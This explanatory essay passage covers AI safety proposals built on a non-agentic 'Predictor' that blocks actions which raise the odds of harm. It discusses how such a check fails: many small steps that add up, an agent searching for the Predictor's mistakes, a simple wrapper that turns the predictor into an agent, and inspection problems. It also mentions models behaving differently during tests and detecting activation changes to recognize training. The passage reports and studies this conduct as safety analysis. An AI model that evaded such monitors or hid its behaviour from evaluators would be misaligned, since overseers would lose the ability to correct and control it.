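The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)], and α is a limit that people set on how much an action may raise the log-odds of harm. If α is 0.69, the program blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of harm. Suppose the patch raises the chance of a serious outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so the program blocks the patch.

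With the same limit, the rule would still allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 20 to 30 percent, because the odds less than double. It would also allow ten actions that each multiply the odds by 1.9, though together they could multiply the odds by about 613. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up and suggest giving the system a total budget for risk. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not always true for a car on a freeway.

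A hostile agent could search for the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries a million harmful variants will find about 100 that pass. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks for future work. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and other controls.

Companies will probably accept a check like this if it is fast. Anthropic already has one AI system review the actions of another, and the reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But a check on a superhuman agent would need a predictor that could forecast the consequences of the agent's plans about as well as the agent could.

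### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor that good would also make an excellent agent. Somebody could write a short program that lists possible actions, asks the Predictor which is most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats:

best action = the a that maximizes Q(goal | do a)

Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of reaching the goal if the program takes action a. The Predictor only answers questions, but the system as a whole pursues a goal.

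LawZero does not dispute this. Fornasiere and colleagues say that people can easily give a language model goals by wrapping it in a program or training it further, and LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions. It argues that the goal would be written in code people can read, and that the Predictor could warn them of harmful plans. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in billions of numbers. But someone with a copy of the Predictor could still write a harmful goal and delete the check, so Fornasiere and colleagues also want restrictions on access.

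*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, because if people are going to build agents anyway, better planning tools will make those agents more capable from the start. This argument is weaker now that agents are widely used and people can study their failures while the agents are still fairly limited.

### Other developers

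Even if one company builds a safe question-answering system, its competitors can still build dangerous agents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that control of the future would then go to an AI from a more reckless developer. Some people who work on oracles therefore think a contained system would be useful mainly for the short time when only its owners have it and can use it to help prevent a disaster. A provability oracle would probably be too limited for this, as Yudkowsky's character Bob complained.

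Companies may fail to adopt stricter limits even if they would all prefer them. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 10 with restricted systems. If only one loosens its limits, it makes 14 and the other makes 4. If both do, accidents reduce their profits to 7 each. Each company makes more by loosening its limits whatever the other does (14 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 4), so both loosen them and make 7 instead of 10.

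An enforced agreement could solve this. In September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. But inspectors would find output channels much harder to monitor than missiles, because a short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent. An inspector who saw a restricted system on Monday would know little about what it was doing on Tuesday. To enforce limits on channels, inspectors would need to know:

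- where every sufficiently capable model is running, including stolen and secret copies
- what software and network connections each one has, at all times and not just during visits
- whether employees are carrying out its instructions by hand, as Alice does

The last of these is hard to define as well as detect. An agreement would have to specify when an engineer who follows an AI's advice stops using a tool and becomes an output channel, as happens when the engineer types in 200 commands without reading them.

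An agreement to build only systems without goals would require inspectors to examine training. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from a system's answers alone, so inspectors would need the data, the code and a reliable record of the training run. Testing the finished system might mislead them if it behaved differently during tests. LawZero's researchers have found that existing language models can often detect when someone has disturbed their activations, and suggest that models might use such signals to recognize training. Inspectors would also have to keep monitoring the system after training, since a developer could later add goals with a much smaller round of reinforcement learning.
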